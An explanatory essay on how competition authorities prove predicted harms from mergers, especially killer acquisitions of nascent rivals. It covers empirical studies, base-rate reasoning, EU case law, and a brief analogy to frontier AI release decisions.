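# Standards of proof for acting on predicted harms: merger control and AI risk

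## What does it mean to prove a harm that has not happened yet?

Merger control is the branch of competition law under which governments review takeovers and block those that would damage competition. In most large economies, companies must report big deals and wait for clearance before closing them, so the reviewing authority has to forecast what would happen with and without the merger. This is hardest when one of the companies has barely begun to compete. Authorities rarely object to deals. The European Commission, which reviews the largest deals in the European Union, approved more than 99% of its cases over the past ten years and cleared 95% without conditions, as The Brussels Times reported in *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026).

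Suppose a company called Alder makes eight of every ten insulin pumps sold in a country. Birch, a start-up, has a smaller and cheaper pump in trials and expects to start selling it in two years. Alder offers to buy Birch. Because Birch has no sales, the deal would not change market shares, so any objection has to rest on what Birch would have done later.

In competition law, a theory of harm is a step-by-step account of how a deal would cause damage. Here, the theory might be that, without the deal, Birch's trials would succeed, the medical regulator would approve the pump, Birch would find the money to manufacture it, and doctors and insurers would accept it as a substitute for Alder's. Alder would then have to cut its prices or improve its own product. The theory also requires that no other start-up is close enough to put the same pressure on Alder if Birch disappears.

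If each of those five links has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Someone could therefore find each link likely and still have to conclude that the story as a whole is probably false.

A theory of harm also needs a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the deal. A start-up has many possible counterfactuals, and *Economic Issues in Assessing Potential and Nascent Competition* (Elzinga, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) lists several. Birch might grow until it competes seriously with Alder. It might survive by specialising, say in pumps for small children, and never threaten Alder. Another pump maker might buy it, and might push the product harder than Birch could alone. A company from outside the market might buy it. Or Alder's next model might drive it out of business.

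Base rates, meaning how often something happens across a whole class of cases, help with part of this. Elzinga and colleagues point out that only 12% of new drug candidates entering clinical trials are approved. But we can't use a base rate for trials to judge whether Birch would have specialised or found another buyer. Such questions also remain unsettled as time passes, so people still argue over whether Instagram, which had about 30 million users when Facebook bought it, would have reached a billion on its own.

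### Two errors, and the rules that divide them

Whoever rules on Alder's offer could block a harmless deal or allow a harmful one. If the deal is blocked, Birch's trials might have failed anyway, or its money might have run out, and Alder's factories might have brought the pump to patients sooner. Investors may also back fewer start-ups if large companies cannot buy them. If a harmful deal is allowed, patients pay too much for years, or never get the better pump and never learn that they missed it. A test that requires stronger proof of harm produces fewer wrongful prohibitions but more wrongful clearances, and only better evidence reduces both.

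The law handles this uncertainty with two rules that people easily confuse. The burden of proof determines which side must supply the evidence and loses if the evidence is insufficient. The standard of proof determines how sure the decision maker must be before treating a claim as established.

The burden of proof has two parts, as the European Union explained in *The Standard and the Burden of Proof in Competition Law Cases* (2024), a note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The legal burden, or the risk of losing, stays with one side. The evidentiary burden, or the job of producing evidence on a given point, can move. Suppose the authority shows that Birch was on course to compete, and Alder answers that the merger will cut manufacturing costs. Under EU rules, Alder then has to prove the savings because it has the figures. Likewise, if the companies argue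 that Birch is about to collapse, they must show that it would soon leave the market for lack of money, that no less harmful buyer exists, and that its assets would also leave the market without the merger.

Courts commonly use three standards of proof. The lowest, "more likely than not", requires a probability above one half. "Clear and convincing" evidence is a higher standard, and proof "beyond reasonable doubt", familiar from criminal trials, is higher still. Merger cases generally fall near the bottom of this range. The European Union's reason is that predictions contain uncertainty that no investigation can remove, so the law cannot require as much proof as it would when judging past conduct. This is a sound argument against requiring near certainty, since authorities could then act against almost no mergers, but it does not show that one half is the right threshold.

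### Four claims about a missing rival

An authority that objects to a purchase like Alder's could be making any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The simplest claim of harm is that Birch would have entered the market and the deal prevents it from doing so. Birch is then a potential competitor, a firm that is not yet in a market but might enter it. *Merger Antitrust Law* (Collins, 2025), a set of course notes from Georgetown University, sets out what a challenger in the United States must establish. The market must already lack competition, since otherwise a new entrant would not improve it. There must be few other firms as well placed to enter; by convention, agencies are unlikely to sue if three or more others have the same advantages. Birch must have had the means and incentive to enter in the near future, and its entry must have been likely to make a material difference.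 "Near future" has no firm definition, but lawyers usually take it to mean about two years. Courts may allow longer if a company has committed the resources and is waiting only for a regulator's approval, as often happens with medicines.

A firm can also hold down prices in a market it never enters. Suppose Alder merges with a large maker of glucose sensors instead of Birch, and the sensor maker could build a pump but does not think it worthwhile at today's prices. If Alder keeps its prices low to deter the sensor maker from entering, patients already benefit from the threat of entry, and they lose that benefit after the merger. A challenger therefore has to prove a fact about the present, namely that Alder is keeping prices low because it believes the sensor maker might otherwise enter. Such proof is hard to find, and Collins notes that American agencies have rarely used the theory since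 1980.

Now suppose Birch makes dosing software with a few thousand users. The software might one day let patients switch from one company's pump to another's without noticing a difference, but nobody can say when or whether it will. Birch is then a nascent competitor, a young firm or product whose competitive importance lies mostly in the future. Elzinga and colleagues reserve the term for firms that have entered the market but do not yet constrain other firms, while the OECD's *Start-ups, Killer Acquisitions and Merger Control* (2020) includes products that have not reached the market.

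The main dispute is over timing. In Collins's account, the theory covers a threat that may arrive at some indefinite point, and whoever challenges the merger need not show that the target was a probable or imminent entrant. Critics can fairly object that this drops the requirements that keep claims about potential competition from being guesswork. Supporters answer that a dominant company has the most reason to buy a potential rival early, before anyone can prove that the rival will succeed.

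Killer acquisitions are a narrower group, takeovers meant to stop the development of a rival product. The OECD illustrates the difference with a retailer that buys a neighbouring store. The retailer can close the store, or keep it open but stop competing with it on price. Customers lose a competitor either way, and if the store closes they lose the store too.

An invented example shows why a company might buy a rival's project and close it. Alder expects to earn $100 million from its pump if Birch never launches, and $60 million if an independent Birch does. Birch would spend $15 million to finish its own pump and then earn $25 million from it, so the project is worth $10 million to its owners. If Alder bought Birch and sold both pumps, it would earn only $105 million, because most of the new pump's buyers would otherwise have bought Alder's old one. After the $15 million needed to finish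 the new pump, Alder would have $90 million, compared with $100 million if it shelved the project. Since competition from Birch would reduce Alder's earnings by $40 million, Alder could pay up to that much for the $10 million project and still not lose money by abandoning it.

Alder would finish the pump if the figures were different, which is why the OECD treats "killer acquisition" as a theory to test and not as a category of deals. It expects such cases to be rarer than the loss of a nascent competitor, because they need more specific conditions. An authority that can show Alder would control a future rival may have grounds to object whether or not Alder would also stop developing the product. Proving that Alder would stop matters mainly where losing the product would make the deal's harms outweigh its benefits. The merger guidelines that the European Commission adopted on 7 December 2026,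 which apply to deals notified from 1 January 2027, are its first to cover killer acquisitions.

The lost product can also be the buyer's own. Alder may have a small pump in its laboratory and drop the project once it owns Birch's, so that patients get one new pump instead of two. The OECD counts this as a version of the same theory. Collins describes a related situation, in which a company outside the market faces a "make or buy" decision and buys. The sensor maker might scrap plans for its own pump and take over Alder. In both situations the authority learns little from the target alone and has to look at the buyer's budgets, staffing and plans, and above all at its ordinary-course documents, which were written for its own business and not for the case. Even these can mislead, because companies also drop duplicate projects to save money, and some of the buyer's projects would have failed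 anyway.

### Who decides

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce merger law in the United States. To stop Alder from closing the deal, either agency has to persuade a federal judge to forbid it. The FTC can also hold a trial before its own administrative judge, but the federal judge's ruling often settles the matter first. The federal judge treats the agency as one of the litigants, hears witnesses and experts from both sides, and reaches an independent view.

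The European Commission investigates the deal and decides for itself whether to allow it, and its decision stands unless the EU's courts annul it. EU law contains no general presumption for or against mergers, and the Commission carries the legal burden whether it clears a deal or prohibits it. A competitor of Alder's could therefore argue in court that the Commission had approved the purchase on weak evidence.

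Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also makes its own decisions, following the method in its *Merger assessment guidelines*, last updated in September 2026. Companies can challenge a decision before a specialist court, the Competition Appeal Tribunal. The tribunal reviews whether the CMA acted lawfully, rationally and fairly, but does not decide the merger afresh.

Under these arrangements, the effect of a judge's doubt depends on the court. If an American judge cannot tell whether Birch would have competed, the agency has failed to make its case and Alder can close the deal. A judge in Luxembourg or London with the same doubt may well leave a prohibition in place if the authority reasoned properly from adequate evidence.

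### Probability, evidence and review

Complaints that merger law demands too much proof, or too little, can refer to three separate things.

One part of proving a predicted harm is showing that it is probable enough. Under a more-likely-than-not standard, any probability above 50% that the Alder deal harms competition is enough to block it. American law complicates this because the legal test itself contains a probability. The statute forbids mergers whose effect "may be" to lessen competition substantially, so a judge has to find only a reasonable probability of harm.

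The quality of the evidence is separate from the probability of harm. One official might put the chance of harm at 70% after reading a newspaper profile of Birch, while a colleague arrives at 55% from trial results, Alder's board papers and interviews with hospital buyers. The colleague's estimate is lower but much better supported. EU courts ask the Commission for "a sufficiently cogent and consistent body of evidence", even though the probability required is only just above one half. When economic analyses conflict, the Commission often turns to internal documents and statements from other companies in the market.

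The intensity of court review is how closely judges examine a decision that an authority has already made. In principle, the EU's courts check the procedure and the facts, and beyond that look only for a "manifest" error of assessment. The European Union acknowledges that in practice the courts examine the evidence thoroughly, checking whether it is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion.

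The European Union also warns that such close review can raise the standard of proof in practice. An authority that expects judges to examine every page will gather more evidence than the stated probability requires and take longer to do so, and it may drop cases it believes are right. The Commission has an interest in making this warning because its own decisions are under review, but others share the concern. *The standard and burden of proof in competition law cases* (OECD, 2024) describes a widespread perception that the rules make it excessively difficult for authorities to prove their cases. The probability stated in the legal test is therefore a poor guide to how hard a case is to win.

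Decisions about artificial intelligence raise the same problem. Suppose a government must decide whether a company may release a frontier AI model, a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Critics fear it will help somebody build a biological weapon. Their theory of harm has links, as the one about Birch did: the model gives real help, a person who wants a weapon gets past the safeguards, and the help turns a failed attempt into a successful one. The counterfactual is uncertain too, since another company might release an equally capable model a few months later. Blocking a harmless model would deprive people of any benefits it might bring, while allowing a dangerous one could lead to a great many deaths. Before the government can choose, someone has to settle who must supply the evidence and how sure the government must be to act on it.

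## How often do companies buy rivals in order to shut them down?

An official weighing Alder's offer for Birch would want to know how often a company in Alder's position buys a rival's product and then drops it. In most industries this is very hard to find out, because outsiders can no longer track a project once a larger company owns it. It is easier for medicines, because companies test new drugs in fixed stages and a commercial database called Pharmaprojects records each candidate's progress whoever owns it.

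### Drug projects

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, used that database to follow 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. They open with the example of Questcor, which had a monopoly on a hormone drug for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 Questcor bought the American rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it.

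One case cannot show how often buyers shut down rivals, and no database records buyers' motives, so the researchers compared acquired drug projects that overlapped with the buyer's own work with those that did not. A project overlapped if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same disease by the same biological mechanism. Nearly a quarter of the acquired projects did. Any project can fail for ordinary reasons, but a buyer has a motive to shut one down only if it competes with something the buyer owns. If overlapping projects stop more often after the sale, deliberate shutdowns may explain the difference.

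After a purchase, projects that overlapped with the buyer's own products or projects were less likely to continue than those that did not. The researchers checked whether each project showed any sign of development in a given year, such as a new trial or a patent application. After the purchase, the adjusted yearly rate was 13.4% for overlapping projects and 17.5% for the others, a relative difference of 23.4%. Before the purchase, the researchers found no detectable difference between the two groups' rates.

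Cunningham and colleagues used this gap to estimate the share of deals that were killer acquisitions. They assumed that projects bought in killer acquisitions have no chance of further development, and that other overlapping projects are developed at the ordinary rate of 17.5%. If n is the share of overlapping acquisitions that are killer acquisitions, then 17.5% × (1 − n) = 13.4%, so n is 23.4%. Since 22.7% of acquired projects overlapped, killer acquisitions made up 0.234 × 0.227, or 5.3%, of all acquisitions. Using projects that nobody bought as the benchmark raises the estimate to 7.4%. These shares correspond to 46 to 63 killer acquisitions a year.

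The researchers consider these estimates conservative, partly because a company might keep a doomed project going for a while before closing it. But the calculation also attributes the whole gap to killing, so it depends on ruling out other reasons for dropping an overlapping project. They tested several:

- A buyer of many projects might keep only the best, but the gap was larger among targets that had a single drug.
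- The buyer might have wanted the scientists, but only 22% of the targets' inventors went to work for the buyer, and those who did produced fewer patents than before.
- The buyer might have wanted the chemistry, but its later drugs were no more similar to the acquired one than its earlier drugs had been.
- The project might have been failing already and therefore cheap, but buyers did not pay significantly less for overlapping targets.

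The gap was also confined to markets with few competing drugs, where a buyer has the most profit to protect. Together these checks are good evidence that overlap itself causes projects to end, but weaker evidence of what the buyer intended when it signed the deal. A company might buy a project in good faith and decide a year later not to pay to develop two similar drugs. Patients would still lose the drug, but the purchase would not have been a killer acquisition. The data are also imperfect. Companies reported ending only 14% of the projects, so the researchers had to treat inactivity as a sign of closure.

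Their other evidence of intent comes from deals near the notification threshold in the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, the American law that makes companies report larger deals before closing them. For most drug start-ups, the relevant threshold was $200 million in 2000, and it has changed every year with the size of the economy. Only purchases of overlapping projects bunched just below it. Of the projects in deals up to 5% below the threshold, 1.8% reached the market, compared with 9.1% in deals up to 5% above it. The researchers found no significant difference when they repeated the test around an imaginary threshold of $150 million.

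A buyer with a harmless but overlapping project also has reason to stay under the threshold, since a review could delay its deal for months. That could explain the bunching, but not why so few of the drugs in deals just below the threshold ever reached the market. If killer acquisitions are concentrated just below the threshold, they will be rarer among the deals that companies report than among all drug deals.

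In *Ex-post evaluation*, a study for the European Commission, Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues (2024) tried to identify the individual deals. They collected 6,315 pharmaceutical deals from 2014 to 2018, including licences and research agreements as well as takeovers. For 3,193 of them, they could tell which drugs the deal covered. Of these, 240 brought together drugs with the same use and mechanism, and in 183 of those a company later dropped at least one of the overlapping drugs.

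Many of the projects in that three-quarters would have ended without any deal, because earlier research that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies that companies abandon more than 80% of all drug projects. Buccirossi and colleagues therefore set aside closures that seemed to have a technical or clinical cause, such as a badly designed trial or too few patients, which left 92 deals. They researched about half of these individually and removed three because the supposedly abandoned drug was still in development.

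Public information could not explain the closures in the remaining 89 deals, or 37% of those with an overlap. The researchers do not call these killer acquisitions, because public sources seldom showed whether doctors would have treated the two drugs as substitutes, or whether the company would have dropped the project anyway. They also trained a statistical model to pick out suspicious deals by features such as the stage of development and the number of competitors, but after examining the deals it picked, they were no more certain about those than about the others. They concluded that only the companies' internal documents could settle most of the cases.

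### Products that disappear

Gautier and Lamesch (2021), in *Mergers in the digital economy*, traced 175 companies that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2017. In more than 60% of cases, the buyer stopped supplying, maintaining or upgrading the product under its original name. That is about ten times the share of killer acquisitions that Cunningham and colleagues estimated for drugs, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 60% includes products that survived under the buyer's name.

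Gautier and Lamesch say a buyer might discontinue a product because it disappointed, because the buyer wanted the technology or staff behind it, or because the buyer wanted to remove a threat. They acknowledge that their data cannot separate these reasons, yet they call for tighter intervention and write that most of the start-ups "are killed in their infancy". The 60% figure does not support that wording. They did find that buyers were more likely to discontinue products from young firms and products close to the buyer's main business. This could reflect buyers removing threats, or companies hiring young teams to work on their main products.

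*Tech Giants and Startup Acquisitions* (Bottan and Gautier, 2025) gives two examples that show how hard it is to tell whether an acquisition killed a product. Microsoft bought Peer5, which made tools for large-scale video streaming, and built it into a Microsoft service, so the product survived without its brand. Apple bought Fleetsmith, which helped businesses manage their Apple devices, and closed it two years later. Apple recommended several replacements, including a similar service of its own. That looks more like killing the product, but Apple may have used Fleetsmith's technology in its own service.

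Bottan and Gautier looked at 327 purchases by the same five companies from 2015 to 2021. By January 2025, 19% of the products were still on offer under their own name and website, and 12% had become part of a larger product. Another 48% had disappeared without an announcement, and buyers had announced the closure of 13%. To find purchases that may have been made to shut down a rival, Bottan and Gautier looked for announced closures that came soon after the purchase, by a buyer with a similar product. Nine products, or about 3% of the purchases, met both conditions by the end of the year after the deal.

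Bottan and Gautier conclude that problematic cases seem relatively rare. Their test could miss some because it leaves out the 156 products that disappeared without an announcement, and a company that bought a rival to shut it down would have little reason to announce the closure. The test could also count harmless closures of redundant products as problematic.

These purchases can also raise concerns when the buyer keeps every product going. According to Gautier and Maitry (2024), a study by Argentesi and colleagues (2021) sorted the companies that Amazon, Facebook and Google bought between 2008 and 2018 by what their products did. Earlier work by the same team found many purchases in artificial intelligence and data analysis. The concern was that these tools, combined with the data the buyers already held, could keep newcomers out.

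The FTC had access to information that academics lack. For *Non-HSR Reported Acquisitions by Select Technology Platforms* (2021), it ordered the same five companies to describe deals from 2010 to 2019 that they had not had to report for routine review, and it counted 616 worth more than $1 million. The FTC studied the size and terms of these deals but did not trace what happened to the products, so its count doesn't show how many were made to shut down a rival.

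*Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions* (Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe, 2025) used patents to study what happened to the technology in more than 1,000 start-up purchases by those five companies and three hardware makers, Cisco, Intel and Qualcomm. Ederer also co-wrote the drug study. If the buyers were suppressing technology, we might expect patenting in the start-up's field to fall after the deal. Patenting was usually rising before the deal, and it kept rising in fields where further acquisitions followed but declined in fields where none did. Other inventors also cited the acquired patents more often than comparable ones.

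Ederer and colleagues conclude that most of the deals combined complementary businesses, but they do not rule out that some buyers acquired a rival to shut it down. Their patent evidence has a large gap, because most of the start-ups held no patents; only 17% of Facebook's targets had any. Citations to a start-up's patents can also rise after its product has closed. More than half of the acquired staff had left within three years, and citations rose less where more of them stayed, which suggests that departing employees spread the ideas. An idea can therefore spread even when customers lose a company that might have competed for their business. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Slack Acquisitions* describes a related loss, in which a buyer absorbs a technology and never fully develops it, even though it did not set out to destroy anything.

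### From a base rate to a single deal

Suppose an authority suspects that a drug company is making a killer acquisition. The authority starts from a base rate of 6%, about the middle of the range that Cunningham and colleagues estimated. Then it finds a board paper estimating how many sales the buyer would lose to the target's drug. A buyer planning to close the project would probably want that figure, but so might a careful buyer planning to sell both drugs.

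Suppose that such a paper turns up in 80% of killer acquisitions and 10% of innocent ones (both figures are invented). Out of 1,000 deals, 60 are killer acquisitions, and 48 of those have the paper. Of the 940 innocent deals, 94 have it. If the authority finds such a paper, the chance that the deal is a killer acquisition is therefore 48 in 142, or 34%. The deal is probably innocent, even though the paper is eight times as likely to turn up in a killer acquisition as in an innocent one.

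The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times as likely the evidence is if the suspicion is true as if it is false. The odds here start at 6 to 94, so to bring them above even, the evidence must be more than 94/6, or about 16, times as likely in a killer acquisition as in an innocent one. In the example, the board paper would have to appear in no more than about 5% of innocent deals.

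The estimate changes if the authority considers a narrower group of acquisitions. Among overlapping acquisitions, an estimated 23.4% were killer acquisitions. In markets with few competing drugs, Cunningham and colleagues found that overlapping projects were 36.3% less likely to be developed than other acquired projects. The same arithmetic would put the share of killer acquisitions among overlapping acquisitions in those markets at 36.3%.

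| Starting group | Base rate | How many times likelier the evidence must be to pass one half | Probability after finding the board paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drug acquisitions | 6% | 15.7 | 34% |
| Overlapping projects | 23.4% | 3.3 | 71% |
| Overlapping projects, few competing drugs | 36.3% | 1.8 | 82% |

Given the same board paper, the accusation is probably false in the first row and probably true in the other two. The companies' lawyers would therefore argue for the widest group and the authority for the narrowest. The authority has the better argument if it can prove the overlap, since there is no reason to ignore a known fact about the deal. But if it uses the overlap to choose a base rate of 23.4%, it cannot also count the overlap as further evidence.

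The European figures leave the base rate uncertain. If all 89 of the unexplained deals that Buccirossi and colleagues found were killer acquisitions, the rate among overlapping deals would be 37%. Evidence that is 1.7 times as likely to appear in a killer acquisition as in another deal would then be enough to make a killer acquisition more likely than not. If only one in ten were, the rate would be under 4%, and the evidence would have to be 26 times as likely. The rate is even less certain for Alder, which sells insulin pumps, because a rate estimated from drugs may not apply to them. Alder could also harm patients by keeping Birch's pump on sale at a higher price, and none of these studies estimates how often that happens.

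### What the prospect of a sale does for start-ups

Even if companies often bought rivals to shut them down, that would not settle what the rules should be, because people start companies partly in the hope of selling them. *Technology Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control* (Manne, Bowman and Auer, 2022) argues that critics of these deals have neglected this incentive. It claims that most mergers benefit consumers and that obstacles to mergers reduce investment in young companies. It opposes lower notification thresholds and proposals that would make the companies prove a deal harmless, arguing that nobody has shown that the deals now allowed do more harm than stricter rules would.

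Cunningham and colleagues point out that whether killer acquisitions encourage people to found companies depends on the price. Birch's project was worth $10 million to its owners, and Alder could afford to pay up to $40 million to eliminate it. At a price of $10 million, the prospect of selling to Alder gives the owners no extra reason to start Birch. A price of $25 million gives them a much stronger reason, but it also rewards founders for designing products close to Alder's, since those are the ones Alder would pay to remove. If Birch were banned from selling to Alder, it could still sell to a company that makes no pumps, though perhaps for less.

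Some researchers doubt that big acquisitions encourage new companies. Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales (2020), in *Kill Zone*, argue that customers have less reason to switch early to a start-up if they expect a platform to buy it, which makes the start-up worth less and deters investors. They report changes in venture capital investment that fit this account after major purchases by Facebook and Google. According to *Killers on the Road of Emerging Start-ups* (2026), purchases by the technology giants reduced both venture funding and the entry of new companies in the markets concerned. However, Jin and colleagues (2023), cited by Ederer and colleagues, found no evidence that the five largest companies' purchases deterred other acquirers from entering the same categories.

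These findings do not directly contradict Manne and colleagues. Purchases by a few dominant companies could discourage investment in the markets where they buy, even if being able to sell a company encourages investment overall.

*The Effects of Startup Acquisitions on Innovation and Economic Growth* (Roldan-Blanco, Schmitz and Fons-Rosen, 2026) estimates the combined effects using a model of the American economy. In the model, banning killer acquisitions alone brings almost no gain once start-ups and established companies have adjusted. The best policy is a high tax on all start-up acquisitions, which cuts their number by more than half. Fewer people start companies under the tax, but established firms innovate more and a larger share of start-up ideas reaches the market. The net benefit is equivalent to a 0.48% rise in consumption.

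An estimate this small could easily change sign. In a 2022 version of the paper, Fons-Rosen and colleagues calculated that a complete ban on start-up acquisitions would lower growth by 0.03 percentage points a year, but would raise it if buyers paid higher premiums than the model assumed.

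## How sure must the European Commission be before it blocks a merger?

The European Commission can start from studies of past deals, but to block Alder's purchase of Birch it would have to show that this particular deal would "significantly impede effective competition". The EU's Merger Regulation sets this test but does not specify how probable the harm must be. The EU's courts worked out an answer between 2002 and 2023, in cases about drinks packaging, recorded music and mobile phones. Companies can challenge a Commission decision in the General Court, known until 2009 as the Court of First Instance, and the losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

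### Convincing evidence

The Commission vetoed a merger between Tetra Laval, the world leader in carton packaging for drinks, and Sidel, the leading French maker of equipment for plastic bottles. The Court of First Instance annulled the veto, and the Court of Justice rejected the Commission's appeal in February 2005 (Agence Europe, *European Commission loses appeal for annulment of Court of First Instance ruling*, 2005).

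Cartons and bottling machines are different products, but the same customers often buy both, and the Commission feared that Tetra Laval would use its hold over cartons to win sales of bottling machines. For this to cause harm, many drinks producers would have to move from cartons to plastic while still buying some cartons. Tetra Laval would have to find it profitable to use discounts or pressure on cartons to sell them Sidel's machines. Other machine makers would have to be unable to match the offer, and Sidel's lead would then have to turn into dominance. The Court of Justice called such chains of cause and effect "dimly discernible, uncertain and difficult to establish", and required evidence of correspondingly high quality.

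The Commission had complained that the lower court raised the standard of proof. The Court of Justice disagreed and said the lower court had only restated that evidence must establish a case "convincingly". The ruling did not settle how probable the harm had to be. A commentary titled *Tetra Laval* predicted that the Commission would bring fewer cases of this kind, because the Court also required it to consider whether a promise not to bundle the products would prevent the harm.

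### The same standard for clearing and blocking

The next dispute concerned the Commission's 2004 decision to allow Sony and Bertelsmann to combine their recorded music businesses. Impala, an association of independent music companies, challenged the decision, and the Court of First Instance annulled it in 2006. The Court of Justice reversed that judgment in July 2008, as WilmerHale explained in *European Court of Justice Overturns CFI's Impala Judgment and Restores Proper Process*.

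Sony and Bertelsmann argued that EU law presumes a merger to be lawful, so the Commission needs less proof to clear one than to block it. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument. The Commission must approve or prohibit a merger according to the outcome "most likely to ensue", and the standard of proof is the same for both decisions.

If the Commission must meet the same standard of proof to block a merger as to clear it, that standard has to be a probability of one half. Suppose it needed a 70% probability of harm to block a merger and a 70% probability of no harm to clear it. A merger with a 55% chance of causing harm would meet neither standard, yet the Commission has to either block it or clear it. Any common standard above one half leaves some mergers in this position, and any common standard below one half would allow either decision for some mergers. The Commission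 could use a 70% standard for blocking if it cleared every other merger, but then it would need only a 30% probability of no harm to clear one. Sony and Bertelsmann had asked for this lighter standard for clearances.

### "Strong probability" and its rejection

In May 2016 the Commission blocked the mobile operator Three from buying O2, a £10 billion deal that would have combined two of Britain's four large mobile operators, according to Krogerus' *ECJ judgment Commission v CK Telecoms (C-376/20 P)* (2023). Three's parent company, now called CK Telecoms, challenged the decision. The Commission had not claimed that the merged company would dominate the market. Lawyers call such disputes "gap cases", as VBB's *CK Telecoms* (2023) explains, and until this case it was unclear what the Commission had to prove in them.

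The General Court annulled the prohibition in May 2020. It required the Commission to show a "strong probability" of significant harm to competition, a standard it placed above "more likely than not" and below proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside on 13 July 2023. Its press release, *The General Court must rule once more* (2023), explains that the standard of proof cannot be particularly high because the Commission is analysing the future. The Commission need only show that a merger is more likely than not to harm competition, and the same standard applies when it wants to show that a merger would not.

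The European Union later made the same argument about predictions to the OECD, but that argument rules out only a very high standard of proof. Lowering the standard to a probability of one half also requires treating clearances and prohibitions equally, and Clifford Chance (2023) noted that the Court referred to the Commission's parallel obligations. The Court did not set the standard below one half, and merger law has no counterpart to the precautionary principle in EU environmental law.

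The General Court had also made mergers harder to block in ways unrelated to the required probability. It required the Commission to prove that Three and O2 were "particularly close" competitors, and to prove that Three competed particularly aggressively on price before calling it an "important competitive force". The Court of Justice ruled that an important competitive force need only influence competition more than its market share would suggest. The General Court had also expected the Commission to allow for cost savings that it assumed come with every merger, but the Court of Justice ruled that not every merger brings savings.

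The Court of Justice sent the case back to the General Court without deciding whether the Commission had been right to block the deal. It did not abandon its 2005 ruling in *Tetra Laval*. Chillin'Competition's *Case‑376/20 P, CK Telecoms* (2023) saw "no revolution" in the judgment and concluded that *Tetra Laval* survives. The two rulings are consistent if *Tetra Laval* is about evidence and *CK Telecoms* is about probability. The Commission reads them this way in its draft *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (published for consultation in April 2026). The standard of proof is the same for all mergers, but a complex theory of harm may need better evidence to meet it.

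### Can a long chain of uncertain steps pass?

If the four steps in the *Tetra Laval* theory are independent and each has an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all four happen is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the Commission would have to clear the merger. A chain of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole, as with the five links in the theory about Birch. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem. For the whole chain to be more likely than not, the steps would need to average just over 84%. If "strong probability" meant 70% (the General Court gave no figure), they would need to average more than 91%.

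An official could misread the phrase "most likely to ensue". In the example, the chain has a 20% chance of breaking at the first step, 16% at the second, 13% at the third and 10% at the fourth. Harm, at 41%, is the most likely of the five outcomes, but the four harmless outcomes add up to 59%. Under the 2023 judgment, the question is whether the merger would or would not impede competition, so those four outcomes count together and the Commission would lose.

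Real cases are often easier than this because the steps are seldom independent. A detailed plan in Tetra Laval's files to sell cartons and machines together might have been good evidence that the plan was profitable, that rivals could not match it and that it would work. If the first step has an 80% chance, and each of the three later steps has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 69%.

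A merger can also cause harm in more than one way. If two independent chains of events each have a 41% chance of holding, the chance that at least one holds is 65%. If both chains start with the same uncertain step, such as drinks producers moving to plastic, the figure falls to 61%. An authority that pleads several theories of harm may therefore have a stronger case than it would with any one of them, though the gain is smaller if the theories share an uncertain step.

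EU courts do not make the Commission assign a probability to each step, but the Court of Justice does require an overall assessment. In *CK Telecoms*, one error it found was that the General Court had examined the Commission's findings one by one without then weighing them together. An overall assessment gives proper weight to evidence that supports several steps at once. It also makes the conjunction problem easier to overlook, because four likely steps make a persuasive story even when they are unlikely to all occur.

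### Potential competitors and lost research

The Commission can also shorten the chain by defining the harm differently. Its 2004 guidelines on mergers between competitors set two conditions for objecting to the loss of a potential competitor. First, the potential competitor either already had to be a significant constraint on the market or had to have a "significant likelihood" of growing into an effective competitive force. Second, too few other potential competitors had to remain to keep up competitive pressure after the merger.

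Under the second version of the first condition, the Commission had to prove a significant likelihood that Birch would have become a serious rival to Alder, but not that it probably would have. The guidelines gave no percentage for this likelihood. The legal test itself therefore included a probability, as the American statute does with "may be", so a case could succeed on a lower chance of entry than the standard of proof seems to require.

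This test applies only when there is an identifiable entrant and a market for it to enter. In *Dow/DuPont* (2017), a merger of two American chemical companies, the Commission objected to the loss of pesticides that nobody had yet discovered. It found that only five companies worldwide, including these two, worked on every stage of pesticide research and development. It compared the five companies' products on sale, projects in development, early lines of research and the size of their research organisations. It also found evidence that the merged company would spend less on research than the two had separately. The Commission allowed the merger on condition that DuPont sell a large part of its pesticide business, including nearly all of the research organisation behind it.

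The Commission could not have said which pesticide farmers would lose, but it did not need to, because a forecast about a whole research programme can meet a standard of proof that a forecast about any one product would fail. Suppose that each line of research has a one-in-ten chance of producing a new pesticide. If the merged company closes one line, farmers probably lose nothing. If it closes eight, there is a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) that at least one of them would have produced a new pesticide.

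The calculation assumes that the company does not move the money to equally promising research. Under the European Commission's 2026 draft, companies can offer evidence that they would do so. But the draft also defines the harm as something closer to the present, namely damage to the process of innovation rivalry rather than "a specific future outcome, which may be uncertain". This makes a case easier to prove without making it more likely that customers will lose a product. The argument for this approach is that rivalry drives companies to innovate well before anyone knows what they will invent.

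Maggiolino (2026), in *Winning the Next Round*, objects to the draft's repeated concern with mergers that concentrate the capacity to innovate. Combining research capabilities has benefits for innovation as well as drawbacks for competition, so in Maggiolino's view it should count against a merger only when it weakens rivalry. The evidence in *Dow/DuPont* would probably pass that test, since it included signs of planned cuts as well as a count of research organisations. A case based only on such a count might not pass.

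### The 2026 guidelines

The guidelines that the Commission adopted on 7 December 2026 replace the 2004 set and a separate 2008 set on mergers between companies that do not compete directly. According to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026), they also explain how companies can prove benefits to innovation and investment that take longer to appear. The details below come from the April draft, and the adopted text may differ.

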